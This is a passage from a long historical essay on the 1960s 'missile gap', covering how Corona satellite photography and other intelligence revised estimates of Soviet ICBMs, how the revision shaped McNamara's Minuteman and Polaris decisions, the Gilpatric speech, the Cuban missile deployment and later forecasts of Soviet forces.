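| 3.6% (U-2, most suspected regions) | 69% | 93% |
| 13.6% (U-2, all suitable land) | 23% | 75% |
| 50% (roughly the position by September 1961) | 0.1% | 25% |

With its limited coverage, the U-2 could plausibly have missed all the missile complexes even if there were ten, so the Air Force's position in early 1960 was defensible. If a search covers half the area and finds nothing, a large hidden force is very unlikely, but the search could easily have missed one or two complexes.

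### From the first film to the summer photographs

Corona made that kind of coverage possible. President Eisenhower approved the programme in February 1958, and the government told the public that the launches were part of a scientific series called Discoverer. A Thor rocket with an Agena second stage carried the satellite into orbit. The satellite's camera swept across the line of flight, photographing the ground in overlapping strips, and the exposed film wound into a capsule. After about a day the satellite ejected the capsule, a small rocket slowed it, and a parachute opened at 60,000 feet. An aircraft waiting over the Pacific tried to hook the capsule out of the air.

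Kenneth Greer, whose official history Ruffner reprints, records that by mid-April 1960 Corona had made 11 launches and recovered nothing. Engineers could only guess from radio data what had gone wrong. In August they recovered a capsule without film from the sea, the first object anyone had brought back from orbit. A week later, on 18 August, they launched a satellite with 20 pounds of film, and a pilot caught its capsule on his third pass.

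That single mission covered more of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights combined. Its pictures were much less sharp than the U-2's, with a ground resolution of roughly 20 to 30 feet. Only about a quarter of the coverage was free of cloud. Interpreters found airfields and anti-aircraft missile sites, but no direct evidence of deployed ICBMs.

The next capsule sank, the next satellite failed to reach orbit, and the film in the one after that broke almost immediately. In December 1960, a mission returned the first satellite pictures of an ICBM site, at Plesetsk in northern Russia. The U-2 that the Soviets shot down in May 1960 was supposed to photograph the same site.

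The Plesetsk pictures did not settle much either. As late as September 1961, the agencies thought the installation might have only two launchers, or might have four or more, and the Navy doubted that it was an ICBM site at all. According to Parkinson and Potter, firm identification came only with another satellite mission in 1962. In June 1961 most of the agencies also treated Polyarnyy Ural as an operational missile site, although the Soviets had abandoned construction there in 1959.

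Signs of a new missile gradually made the evidence easier to understand. On 24 October 1960 a new type of ICBM exploded at Tyuratam while being prepared for its first test. Moscow Radio reported that Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the head of the Soviet missile forces, had died in an air crash. American analysts noticed an unusual number of flights into Tyuratam from the 25th, followed by three months without a launch. Clandestine sources later described an explosion that had killed or injured hundreds.

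Data from launches in February and March 1961 confirmed that the Soviet Union was testing a smaller missile, the SS-7. Its fuel could stay in the tanks, and it needed far fewer support facilities. In April a second new missile, the SS-8, appeared. If better missiles were on the way, Soviet leaders had a good reason not to deploy many SS-6s, which would explain why nobody could find them.

Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, then directly supported the idea that the Soviet ICBM force was small. He had made contact with the CIA and the British in August 1960 and first met their officers in person the following April. In a report of 16 May 1961, he called the missile gap a hoax. Penkovsky said Khrushchev wanted the world to think he had a tremendous ICBM force when it was practically non-existent. He also warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles,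 because the whole economy was working towards them.

Penkovsky later supplied thousands of pages of secret military documents, but in May 1961 the CIA had known him for only a few months, and he was passing on what senior officers believed. In the CIA estimate three weeks after his report, the agencies still put the number of launchers at 50 to 100. A footnote mentions clandestine information, probably from Penkovsky, that talk of hundreds of Soviet ICBMs was only "idle talk".

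The decisive photographs came from two missions launched on 16 June and 7 July. The recovery aircraft missed the first mission's capsule, which had to be retrieved from the sea, and the camera failed part-way through the second mission. Even so, by September interpreters had identified three ICBM complexes (Yur'ya and Yoshkar-Ola, north-east of Moscow, and Verkhnyaya Salda in the Urals) and a possible fourth near Kostroma. Two of the four had not been on any list of suspected sites.

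All three confirmed complexes were still under construction. At Yur'ya, the most advanced, interpreters saw eight launchers in four pairs, which they thought would be finished early in 1962. The pads resembled a new pair at Tyuratam that seemed to be for the smaller missiles. Many of the other places analysts had suspected turned out to have no ICBM complex.

### Fifteen weeks in 1961

On 21 September 1961, the agencies replaced the missile figures in their 7 June estimate with those in NIE 11-8/1-61, which opened with the announcement of a "sharp downward revision".

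| | June 1961 | September 1961 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers in mid-1961: majority view | 50–100 | 10–25 (in September) | 4 |
| State Department's intelligence bureau | 75–125, possibly 200 | Joined the majority | |
| Army and Navy | "A few" | Joined the majority | |
| Air Force | At least 120 | About 50 | |
| Launchers by mid-1963: majority view | 150–300 | 75–125 | 91 |
| Air Force | 550 | About 250 | |
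| Complexes confirmed outside the test range | None | Three, all unfinished | |

The reduction mattered because, with 10 to 25 launchers, the Soviet Union could destroy some American cities but could not disarm the United States. In June the agencies had calculated that about 100 launchers would give it a moderate assurance of severely damaging SAC's airbases in a single salvo. A panel of outside experts reviewed the evidence early in September and concluded that the Soviet missiles were not an adequate first-strike force.

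The majority's figure for 1961 was still too high. The agencies had good coverage of only about half of the Soviet railway network, so they allowed for a few finished complexes that they had not found. Their forecast for 1963 was about right. An ICBM complex took about two years to build, so the new photographs of construction sites in 1961 revealed a good deal about the force of 1963. The U-2's pictures of parked bombers had not offered such clues to future strength.

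The Air Force dissented. Its intelligence chief argued that Soviet engineers were still firing the SS-6, that they could have adapted the simpler new pads to take it, and that the missile had been ready for deployment for more than 18 months. The dissent also cited the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy during the Berlin crisis as a sign of a substantial missile force. This last argument was weak, because a bluffing leader would have behaved the same way. In June the Air Force had likewise attributed the lack of evidence to extreme Soviet secrecy, an argument that no failed search could refute. Even so, it cut its own estimate by more than half in 15 weeks.

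The same satellite photographs confirmed that Soviet medium-range missiles threatened Western Europe. The agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for these missiles, most of them within reach of Western European targets. They had given almost the same figure in June, but interpreters could now identify about 50 sites with roughly 200 pads between the Baltic and southern Ukraine.

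On 25 September, four days after the agencies approved the secret estimate, the columnist Joseph Alsop reported in *The Washington Post* that the government had cut its maximum figure for Soviet ICBMs from about 200 to well under 50. Alsop had been one of the most active promoters of the claim that there was a missile gap.

### How much credit does Corona deserve?

Parkinson and Potter conclude their history by crediting Corona with ending the "dark era" of guesswork. Their own account supports a more mixed verdict, because the right answer was available before Corona's decisive photographs to anyone prepared to believe it. In 1959, before Corona had returned any film, signals intelligence (intercepted messages, radar tracking and the signals that missiles transmit during tests) had persuaded the agencies to abandon the idea that the Soviet Union was running a crash missile programme. By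 June 1961, still before the decisive photographs, the Army and Navy had estimated that it had only "a few" launchers. Penkovsky had also said that the missile force hardly existed.

The best evidence that Corona helped end the missile gap is the timing of most agencies' decision to lower their missile estimates. In June they already had Penkovsky's first report and months of data from the new series of tests, but they still estimated 50 to 100. By September they estimated 10 to 25. Corona's June and July photographs were the most important new evidence in between, though test data had also continued to accumulate. In June, analysts had not known whether a run of failed launches meant redesigned parts, inexperienced crews or a new missile. By September they could see that the trouble lay mostly with the new missiles.

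Analysts also needed other sources to interpret the photographs. They could count eight unfinished launchers at Yur'ya but could not tell from the picture alone which missile the launchers were for. If they were for the SS-6, as the Air Force thought possible, they might have been usable as soon as they were finished. Test data and earlier photographs of Tyuratam made it more likely that they were for the SS-7, which the agencies did not expect to be ready until the second half of 1962. Only someone like Penkovsky could report that Khrushchev knew his boasts were false.

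A clear Corona photograph of a suspected site with no launchers ruled that site out, whereas Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel, could be mistaken and test data could be ambiguous. Corona therefore deserves most of the credit for changing the majority's mind in the summer of 1961, though it confirmed what the Army, the Navy and Penkovsky had already said.

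## Did the truth about Soviet missiles slow the build-up?

By late September 1961 President Kennedy had good evidence that the Soviet Union had only a few dozen ICBMs at most. If fear of a larger Soviet force had been driving American orders, those orders should then have fallen. Instead the United States went on to build 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs and 41 submarines carrying Polaris missiles, more than Eisenhower had ordered. It still built far fewer than the Air Force wanted, and the new intelligence probably helped Defense Secretary Robert McNamara refuse the rest.

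### Orders before the September estimate

Minuteman was a solid-fuel missile kept ready to fire in an underground silo. Polaris submarines each carried 16 missiles and could launch them while submerged. Both were much harder to destroy in a surprise attack than bombers parked on a runway.

According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*, a State Department digest of the Kennedy administration's national security papers, Eisenhower left a goal of 540 Minutemen by mid-1964 and authority for 19 Polaris submarines. In March, Kennedy's *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget* (1961) asked for ten more submarines, for a total of 29, and for deliveries to rise from five a year to one a month. Kennedy replaced three planned squadrons of railway-mounted Minutemen with three larger squadrons in silos. He also doubled Minuteman production capacity but did not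 yet order the missiles to fill it. By November the Air Force had 600 Minutemen on order.

Kennedy told Congress that the United States "has not led the world in missile strength". But early in February a newspaper had reported, apparently after a briefing by McNamara, that the missile gap was unlikely to materialise. The administration was therefore ordering more missiles when its own Secretary of Defense already doubted the gap.

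McNamara had another reason for the orders. In his February budget review, published by the Office of the Historian, he argued that deterrence depended on what would survive a Soviet attack and hardly at all on how many missiles each side had beforehand. American bombers stood on about 60 unprotected bases, and only a third could take off within 15 minutes. An attacker could cut off all high-level command by destroying about a dozen sites. McNamara wanted Polaris and Minuteman because they would remove this weakness.

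That argument depended on the missile gap more than it appears to. An attacker needs at least 60 working missiles to endanger 60 airbases, and the Soviet Union had four launchers. If McNamara had known the right figure in February, he would still have wanted protected missiles for the mid-1960s, when the Soviet force would be larger, but he would have had much less reason to hurry.

### A thousand Minutemen or 2,600

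The larger decision came in the autumn. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* set out a force for 1967 roughly half the size of the one the services proposed. The White House received it shortly after 23 September, within days of the new intelligence estimate. The table shows the two programmes from Eisenhower's last month in office onwards. The Minuteman figures for September 1961 include a mobile version, which the United States never deployed.

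| | Minuteman | Polaris missiles (submarines) |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower, January 1961 | 540 by mid-1964 | 304 (19) |
| Kennedy's orders before September 1961 | 600 | 464 (29) |
| McNamara, September 1961 | 1,000 by mid-1967 | 656 (41) |
| Air Force and Navy, September 1961 | 2,600 by mid-1967 | 720 (45) |
| McNamara, late 1963 | 1,200 by mid-1969 | 656 (41) |
| **What the United States built** | **1,000** | **656 (41)** |

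Eisenhower's 540 was a goal for mid-1964, when McNamara planned to have 600. Comparing it with the final 1,000 therefore does not show that Kennedy nearly doubled the programme. Nobody knows how many more Richard Nixon would have ordered if he had won the election.

For the 1963 budget alone, the Air Force wanted 600 more Minutemen, but McNamara recommended 100. The Army and Navy chiefs also thought the country should buy no more than 100. The services tended to favor their own weapons. The Air Force recommended no new Polaris missiles, and the Navy recommended no mobile Minutemen.

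McNamara's main objection to the services' larger force was that it would destroy little more than the smaller one. His staff estimated what each force could do after a well-executed Soviet surprise attack. Under middling assumptions for 1967, either force would destroy 79% of the industrial floor space in the largest Soviet cities. The larger force would destroy 25% of hardened missile silos instead of 7%, but that would still leave most of them intact. It would also add about $10 billion over five years to a programme of $31 billion.

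He also rejected the aim of being able to disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike. Moscow could defeat the attempt cheaply, for instance by sending missile submarines to sea, and would probably find the American position intolerable, "thus risking the provocation of an arms race". None of these objections depended on the Soviet missile force being small. Diminishing returns, for example, would have been an argument against 2,600 Minutemen even if the Soviet Union had had 200 launchers in 1961.

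### How far intelligence held the number down

The order of events also counts against giving the September estimate all the credit. McNamara had sent a draft of his proposals to the Air Force by 29 August. Curtis LeMay, by then the Air Force's chief of staff, complained to the Secretary of the Air Force that cuts so far below what the services had recommended were "not justified" (LeMay 1961, *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18*). He wrote this three days before the intelligence agencies approved their sharp downward revision. McNamara had therefore decided to refuse the larger programme before the revision was official.

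McNamara may well have known that the new estimate was coming. The summer's Corona film had reached the photo interpreters, and the figure he gave Kennedy, 25 to 50 Soviet launchers, falls between the agencies' June and September estimates. But the new estimate cannot explain why he chose 1,000 Minutemen, because he was still planning against much larger Soviet forces. He assured Kennedy that even if the Air Force's most pessimistic forecast came true, the two countries would have about 850 ICBMs each in mid-1964. The estimate of 21 September made that forecast look far too high, since even the Air Force now expected only about 250 Soviet launchers by mid-1963, but McNamara did not change his plan.

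The better evidence that intelligence restrained the programme is McNamara's statement that if the Soviet Union began building a much larger force, "we are confident that we will find out about it in time". The United States could then expand its own programme. McNamara was raising Minuteman production capacity to more than 60 missiles a month. A new missile in a silo would take about 26 months from order to deployment, slightly longer than a Soviet ICBM complex took to build. If satellites photographed the construction early, the extra American missiles would be ready only some months after the Soviet ones, and the United States had a large enough lead to tolerate the delay.

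This confidence, which Herman would call capability, let McNamara buy a factory that could make more missiles instead of buying the missiles themselves. Without satellites, he would have had to decide in 1961 how many missiles to have in 1967 and keep to that number, and the Air Force's request for 2,600 would have been harder to turn down.

The Bird and Bird collection says the corrected estimate gave the government a new basis for its weapons purchases in 1962 and 1963. Officials did start to use the lower figures in arguments inside the administration, but the claim describes what the administration bought less accurately.

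### The officials who wanted fewer

Several of Kennedy's advisers noticed at once that McNamara's own analysis could justify a smaller force. *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* reports that most of the president's senior staff thought the forces proposed in the new defence budget were larger than anyone could justify "on purely military grounds", especially given the latest intelligence. They asked, for example, why the country needed 41 Polaris submarines threatening 200 Soviet cities when the 29 already under way could threaten about 150.

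The Budget Bureau and Carl Kaysen, a deputy to the president's national security adviser, pressed for cuts in the missile programme but, according to the Office of the Historian, did not succeed. This comes close to a direct test of whether better information would reduce the build-up. The information had arrived, senior officials had concluded from it that the programme should be cut, and the president had their advice before he sent his budget to Congress, but he kept most of McNamara's programme.

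One obstacle was public opinion. Taylor's group warned that Americans widely believed security required ever more missiles and aircraft. Kennedy had made the missile gap a campaign issue, so his administration would have to explain why "deceleration" was now the right policy. McNamara did plan to cut spending on strategic forces, from $9.3 billion in the 1962 budget to $4.1 billion in 1967, but only after the United States had bought most of the missiles.

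The need to keep production capacity ready was another reason to keep buying missiles. In *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara, August 7*, Lemnitzer (1961), chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, stressed that the country should keep a production base from which it could expand the Minuteman force quickly. This was sensible, and it fitted McNamara's own idea of waiting for evidence before buying more. Keeping that base made it safer to order fewer missiles, but it also made it awkward to stop ordering them, because a production line stays ready only if it has work.

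Kennedy himself had doubts about the build-up. In the National Security Archive's *Meeting on the Defense Budget* (1962), a transcript of a White House recording from 5 December 1962, he reasoned that the missiles were good only for deterrence, because neither side could strike first without suffering terrible damage, and that the United States already had enough to deter. "I don't see quite why we're building as many as we're building," he said. AccessWDUN's *Tapes* (2002), a news report on the same recording, reports that he also worried about falling behind the Soviet Union. The two remarks are compatible, since a president can think he has too many missiles today and still fear stopping too soon.

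### One number, several reasons

If strategic doctrine had determined the size of the force, the force should have changed when the doctrine did. In 1961 McNamara said his programme was needed to destroy Soviet bombers and missiles after a Soviet attack. In 1962 he put more weight on limiting damage to the United States, and in 1963 on "assured destruction", the certain ability to wreck the Soviet Union after absorbing a first strike.

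An official who reviewed the Pentagon's August 1963 paper on strategic forces compared these arguments with the numbers. In comments that the Office of the Historian has published, the official pointed out that the planned American force had stayed at around 2,000 ballistic missiles. Over the same period, better intelligence had cut the list of most urgent Soviet targets for those missiles from 1,225 in the 1961 plan to 750 in the 1963 plan.

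The same official questioned the worst-case reasoning behind a goal of 1,200 Minutemen instead of 950. To make the extra 250 look useful, the Pentagon had combined six unfavourable assumptions about such things as Soviet defences and American reliability. Suppose that each was as likely as not, which was generous to the pessimists, and that they were independent. The chance that all six would come true together was then

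0.5⁶ = 1/64, or about 1.6%.

Even in a war that went comparatively well for the United States, the extra missiles would reduce American casualties only from 84.5 million to 81 million. The official suspected that McNamara had settled on the smallest number he thought the services would accept. That guess explains better than any of the doctrines why the number stayed the same while the rationale changed.

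The official then declined to press for a cut because it would save little money in the next budget and would give an easy target to supporters of Barry Goldwater, the conservative senator who became the Republican presidential candidate in 1964.

By the end of 1963 the case for fewer missiles was even stronger. Kermit Gordon, who ran the Budget Bureau, drew on McNamara's own figures in *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* (Gordon, 1963). McNamara's test was whether American forces could retaliate by killing 30% of the Soviet population and destroying half of Soviet industry. Gordon noted that they could do so in 1969 without any Minuteman missiles under expected conditions, and that 950 Minutemen would almost meet the test under pessimistic ones.

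Gordon nevertheless asked only for a slower schedule, which would save $571 million in the coming budget, and was willing to keep 1,200 as the planning goal. He expected objections, including that it would be hard to persuade Congress and the public to accept the first military budget with no further strategic build-up.

McNamara cut the goal from 1,300 missiles to 1,200 in 1963 and later settled on 1,000. The estimates of Soviet strength probably contributed, along with cost and the diminishing value of each extra missile. But the cuts affected only planned missiles. In his defence message early in 1965, reported in Time's *Defense More for Less*, President Johnson claimed more than 850 ICBMs, more than 300 Polaris missiles and three times as much ready nuclear power as four years before. At the time, American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 250 to 350 ICBM launchers by the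 middle of that year.

Intelligence therefore seems to have helped cap the American force when the Air Force wanted more than twice as many Minutemen. It did much less to bring the force down towards what American planners thought they needed. Admirers of satellite reconnaissance tend to compare the 1,000 Minutemen with the Air Force's demands, while critics of the build-up compare them with Soviet strength, and both comparisons are accurate.

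### What Johnson and McNamara said in 1967

Two men who took part in these decisions later said that ignorance had made the United States build too much. Speaking informally in Nashville in March 1967, Johnson said that space photography had been worth ten times the cost of the whole space programme because it revealed how many missiles the Soviet Union had and showed that earlier American guesses were far too high. "We were building things we didn't need to build," he said.

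McNamara made the point more carefully in a speech in San Francisco that September. He said the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had more accurate information about the forces the Soviet Union was *planning*. The Soviet Union had had few missiles in 1961 but could have built many, and a cautious planner had to insure against that.

Johnson's remark fits the orders of early 1961, when the agencies were still forecasting hundreds of Soviet launchers, but not the later orders. Kennedy already had the corrected estimate when he approved the plan for 41 submarines and about 1,000 Minutemen. In 1963 the administration was still planning to add Minutemen, even though it had two years of satellite photographs and its budget director was pointing out that it hardly needed the extra missiles.

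This objection does not refute McNamara's version, because a count of launchers in 1961 could not show what the Soviets planned for 1967. His own memorandum shows how far his planning exceeded the evidence. The target list he used implied between 400 and 1,100 Soviet ICBMs in mid-1965, whereas by October 1963 the agencies expected 250 to 350.

But there is a problem with McNamara's argument. He had told Kennedy in 1961 that the size of the future Soviet force depended on decisions that Moscow might not yet have made, and which American decisions would influence. Spies and satellites cannot reveal decisions that have not been made. The Soviet Union went on to deploy more than 1,000 ICBMs by about 1970, well above what American intelligence had forecast in 1963. If McNamara had foreseen that force, he might have found it harder to justify stopping at 1,000 Minutemen.

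Johnson and McNamara were also each arguing for a policy when they made these remarks. Johnson was defending the cost of the space programme. McNamara was trying to hold back a large and expensive missile defence system, which he feared would set off another round of building. The missile gap gave him a convenient example of a costly overreaction. Neither man mentioned that the administration had turned down advice to build less.

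### Gilpatric tells Moscow

The September estimate was secret, and a leak to a newspaper columnist did not commit the government to anything. On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, gave the official version in a speech to business leaders at Hot Springs, Virginia. The White House had approved the speech. Gilpatric listed American bombers, missiles and submarines, and said that the United States could hit back after a surprise attack with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could deliver by striking first. He added that the Iron Curtain was not so impenetrable that Americans had to take the Kremlin's boasts at face value.

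Khrushchev learned from Gilpatric that Washington knew how few missiles he had and was confident enough to announce it. Roger Hilsman, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau at the time, later argued that the Americans' knowledge was what made this frightening. For four years Khrushchev had put pressure on the West, most recently over Berlin, by threatening it with missiles he did not have. Once the Americans knew the truth, the threat lost most of its value. They presumably also knew where some of the Soviet launchers were.

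The benefits are plausible but hard to date. Bird and Bird write that the new intelligence exposed Khrushchev's deception just as the Berlin crisis was reaching its peak. It surely made American leaders less worried about standing firm. But Khrushchev dropped his deadline for a Berlin settlement on 17 October, four days before Gilpatric spoke, so Gilpatric's speech cannot have caused that retreat. The speech also did not provoke the largest nuclear explosion in history, which the Soviet Union set off on 30 October, because Khrushchev had already announced that test on 17 October.

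### Missiles for Cuba

The most serious charge against the Gilpatric speech is that it helped to bring about the Cuban missile crisis. According to this argument, as long as Americans believed that Khrushchev had a large missile force, he could enjoy some of its benefits without building one. When that belief collapsed, he needed real missiles that could reach the United States, and soon. He had few ICBMs but hundreds of medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which could hit American cities from Cuba.

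In mid-1962 the Soviet Union had 38 ICBM launchers at home, and that year it planned to put 40 launchers in Cuba. The deployment would have roughly doubled the number of Soviet land-based missiles able to reach the United States, in a few months and at a fraction of the cost of new ICBMs.

The state of the ICBM programme supports this too. American intelligence agencies concluded in the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8–63* (1963) that the Soviet Union had interrupted its ICBM deployment in the summer and autumn of 1962, mainly for technical reasons. It was probably modifying the SS-7, its most successful missile, and was having persistent trouble with the SS-8. Soviet ships were carrying the shorter-range missiles to Cuba during those same months. The Soviet government had an obvious use for them as a stopgap while its long-range missiles were delayed.

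None of this shows that Gilpatric's speech led Khrushchev to send missiles to Cuba. The Soviet Union was behind whether or not anyone said so, and the published American budget showed that new orders would put it further behind. Khrushchev approved the deployment in May 1962, seven months after the speech, but the United States had also backed an invasion of Cuba by exiles in April 1961 and begun a new covert campaign against Fidel Castro's government that November. Khrushchev later said his main purpose was to defend Cuba, and that a better balance of missiles was a further advantage. He also resented the American missiles in Turkey, which could reach the Soviet Union in minutes, and he may have hoped to reopen the question of Berlin from a stronger position.

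Defending Cuba does not fully explain why Khrushchev chose missiles that could reach as far as Washington. Soviet troops on the island with shorter-range nuclear weapons could have made an American invasion very dangerous, and the United States would probably have found them easier to tolerate. The longer-range missiles make more sense if Khrushchev also wanted to repair the strategic balance. That became more urgent once Soviet weakness was exposed, because he could no longer hide it with talk. The Gilpatric speech can reasonably be counted as a contributing cause of the Cuban deployment, but its critics have not produced the evidence about Khrushchev's thinking between October and May needed to call it decisive.

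### The Soviet build-up that followed

The later Soviet build-up is even harder to trace to the speech. Much of it was already under way, as Penkovsky had warned five months before Gilpatric spoke. By October 1963 American intelligence had identified 18 ICBM complexes with about 220 launchers, finished or under construction. According to the Office of the Historian document, the Soviet Union had begun all of these complexes before December 1961. Planners must have chosen nearly all of the sites before they heard of the speech.

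American analysts found no new Soviet missile complexes in 1962 and 1963. Some should have appeared if exposure had set off a rush to build. The analysts saw a pause, which they called a year of "reappraisal", and expected the Soviet Union to improve its forces "at a moderate pace". They thought Moscow was not trying to match the number of American missiles.

Moscow may still have responded more slowly, because a new type of missile takes years to develop. It approved the SS-9, a very large ICBM, in April 1962 and the smaller and cheaper SS-11 in March 1963. These two missiles made up most of the force that caught up with the United States at the end of the decade. Both decisions came after the Gilpatric speech, which is consistent with exposure having influenced them, but the dates fit several other explanations equally well.

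The most popular explanation for the Soviet build-up is humiliation over Cuba. Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet diplomat who negotiated the withdrawal of the missiles, reportedly warned an American counterpart that the United States would never be able to do this to the Soviet Union again. Humiliation could explain the SS-11, which Moscow approved five months after the crisis, but not the SS-9, which it approved six months before.

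The American build-up may have been a more important cause of the Soviet one than either embarrassment. McNamara said in his 1967 speech that the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to his own. In June 1962 he had announced that in a nuclear war the United States would aim first at military forces and try to spare cities. Khrushchev told his colleagues on 1 July that this was aggressive, and he suspected that McNamara was preparing the ground for a rapid increase in the American arsenal. The National Institute for Public Policy disputes the general idea that American programmes drove Soviet ones, and McNamara's statement does not settle the matter, since he had no more access to Soviet deliberations than anyone else in Washington.

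*The Evolution of Soviet Strategic Arms, 1945-1972* (Gorton, 1980), a master's thesis based mainly on secondary works, links the drive for parity with the United States to a later decision, at the Soviet Communist Party congress of 1966. Leonid Brezhnev and his colleagues had removed Khrushchev by then, and they were probably more willing to pay for missiles. But new missiles and their launch complexes took so long to develop and build that the congress can at most have endorsed or enlarged a programme already well under way.

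The Soviet Union also had good military reasons to build, whatever the Americans said. Its older missiles were slow to prepare and mostly stood in the open. In 1963 American analysts estimated that 80 to 85% of the force was at unprotected sites. A state that knows its rival can find such missiles from space has a strong incentive to put them in silos and to build more, so that some survive an attack. The Soviet Union did both. By supplying the locations, Corona may have done more to encourage Soviet building than Gilpatric did.

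### What disclosure does to the side that is behind

In the autumn of 1961, Washington revised its estimate of Soviet missile strength, and a month later it told Moscow that it had done so. The revision made the United States safer with little risk, since it removed a false reason to build more missiles and a false reason to fear a Soviet first strike. The disclosure was riskier. It deprived Khrushchev of a bluff that had made Berlin more dangerous, but the bluff had also been a cheap substitute for missiles. Without it, he had to either accept weakness in public or replace the bluff with real military strength.

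The weaker side's response probably depends on what else it hears. Gilpatric told Moscow that it was far behind while the United States was still ordering missiles, so Soviet leaders had good reason to expect the gap to grow. Taylor's group considered this problem in November 1961 and suggested that the administration could publicly stress that its build-up was slowing. The official who reviewed the 1963 plan similarly argued that a lower American goal might help disarmament if Washington explicitly told Moscow about it, but would probably have little effect otherwise.

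In January 1964 Johnson proposed that both sides freeze their strategic missiles and bombers at existing numbers, with inspections. The freeze would have preserved the American lead, leaving the Soviet Union with about a quarter as many ICBMs as the United States. Soviet negotiators rejected it as inspection without disarmament.

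## What changed once each side could count the other's missiles?

In 1964 Soviet negotiators rejected a missile freeze that came with inspectors. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile launchers without inspectors, because each could count the other's from space. By then the American debate had largely shifted from how many missiles the Soviet Union had to how many it would build, how accurate they were and what they were for, and Americans got some of those things badly wrong.

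### What a camera could settle

Missile silos took so long to build that satellites could hardly miss them. Satellites could also photograph submarines in port and bombers on their airfields. Herman writes that once satellite photography had matured, there was little doubt about how many missiles, ships, aircraft or tanks the Soviets had. When the two sides exchanged figures for the arms agreements of the 1970s and 1980s, the Western estimates proved accurate in most respects.

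The quality of the weapons was harder to judge than their number. Analysts intercepted the signals that Soviet missiles transmitted during tests and used them to estimate how much a missile could carry and how many warheads it released, even if no Westerner had seen it. They had more trouble estimating its accuracy, and photographs could not show how Soviet leaders intended to use it.

Even when they could count Soviet missiles, American officials disagreed in 1969 about what the SS-9 could do and what Moscow intended. Analysts knew that the missile could carry three warheads. The Pentagon said that these could destroy American Minuteman missiles in their silos, which would have justified the missile defence system that President Nixon wanted. CIA analysts replied that the three warheads could not be aimed at separate targets, and repeated their view that Moscow was not seeking the ability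 to win with a first strike.

Defense Secretary Melvin Laird took the paragraph as an attack on the administration's policy, and the CIA director, Richard Helms, reluctantly removed it. The State Department's intelligence chief put it back as a dissenting footnote. According to McDonald, the Soviet Union never equipped the SS-9 with warheads that could be aimed separately.

### Forecasts that ran low

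In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter challenged the common belief that American intelligence always exaggerated Soviet strength. He found that forecasts from the 1960s were often lower than what the Soviet Union later deployed. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) drew on his work to argue that American weapons did not drive Soviet ones.

Declassified estimates support Wohlstetter on ICBMs. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Garthoff compared the agencies' forecasts with the number of launchers the Soviet Union later had in service.

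| Date of estimate | Forecast of Soviet ICBM launchers | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| October 1963 | 400–700 by mid-1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–800 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1966 | 800–1,100 by mid-1971 | 1,371 a year earlier |

Even the Air Force, which had forecast far too many missiles in 1960, expected only 600 to 900 by 1970.

U.S. intelligence agencies were usually right about the current Soviet force and the next year or two, because they could see the silos under construction. Beyond that they had to guess at Moscow's goal, which they took to be "a satisfactory deterrent" of a few hundred protected missiles. In 1964 they wrote, without dissent, that they did not expect the Soviet Union to try to match the total number of American missiles and bombers. They held this view for four more years. Garthoff, who had worked on such estimates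 himself, finds this hard to understand, since the United States also said it wanted only to deter, yet was buying more than 1,000 ICBMs.

In the 1950s, analysts had assumed that Moscow wanted to be able to disarm the United States, and forecast too many missiles. They then assumed in the 1960s that it wanted much less, and forecast too few. Satellites gave them a more accurate missile count to start from but did not help them judge Soviet plans.

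Wohlstetter's finding does not hold for everything analysts tried to forecast. In the late 1960s, analysts thought the Soviet Union might deploy up to 7,000 launchers for missile defence, but it built far fewer. McDonald also cites later CIA research showing that the estimates overstated the Soviet Union's plans to modernise its forces in every year from 1974, when Wohlstetter published, to 1986.

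Wohlstetter also thought "arms race" was a misleading name for the rivalry. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, partly agreed, but thought the public had some reason to use the term, because each country treated the other as its main adversary and followed the details of its weapons programmes almost desperately.

The low forecasts are evidence against the simple explanation that fear, based on inflated estimates of Soviet forces, drove American weapons production. But they did not calm the arms race in the long run. When the Soviet force grew past every forecast, many people in Washington concluded that the CIA had been complacent. Garthoff attributes part of the alarm of the 1970s to this reaction.

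They also saw the Soviet build-up as proof that American restraint did not work. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, told Congress in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build", a line that several former officials repeated to the National Institute for Public Policy. The United States added 1,060 missiles and bombers between 1963 and 1967, and the Soviet Union added 1,050 in the next five years. But Brown left out that the United States, having stopped adding missiles, was by then preparing to put several warheads on each one, which was a cheaper way to stay ahead.

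### Missile defence and multiple warheads

Intelligence about Soviet defences was one of the main arguments for those extra warheads. In a November 1961 estimate that Garthoff reprints, the agencies described defence against ballistic missiles as perhaps the largest Soviet weapons development programme. A month earlier the Soviet defence minister had announced that his country had "solved the problem" of hitting a missile in flight. In the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963), the agencies suggested that Moscow might combine such defences with a smaller but very effective missile force to offset American superiority.

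The Soviet Union built a missile defence system around Moscow. Some American officials, mainly in the Air Force and the Pentagon, suspected that a new anti-aircraft missile, the SA-5, was also meant for missile defence, because it was designed to hit targets at high altitude and American bombers were supposed to fly in low. They were wrong, and in Garthoff's view they had forgotten that Soviet air defences also had to deal with other countries' aircraft.

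American officials argued for multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), warheads that one missile can release towards different targets, because the extra warheads could overwhelm Soviet interceptors. Suppose the Soviet Union had 1,000 interceptors that never missed. They could stop 1,000 missiles carrying one warhead each, but if each missile carried three, 2,000 warheads would get through.

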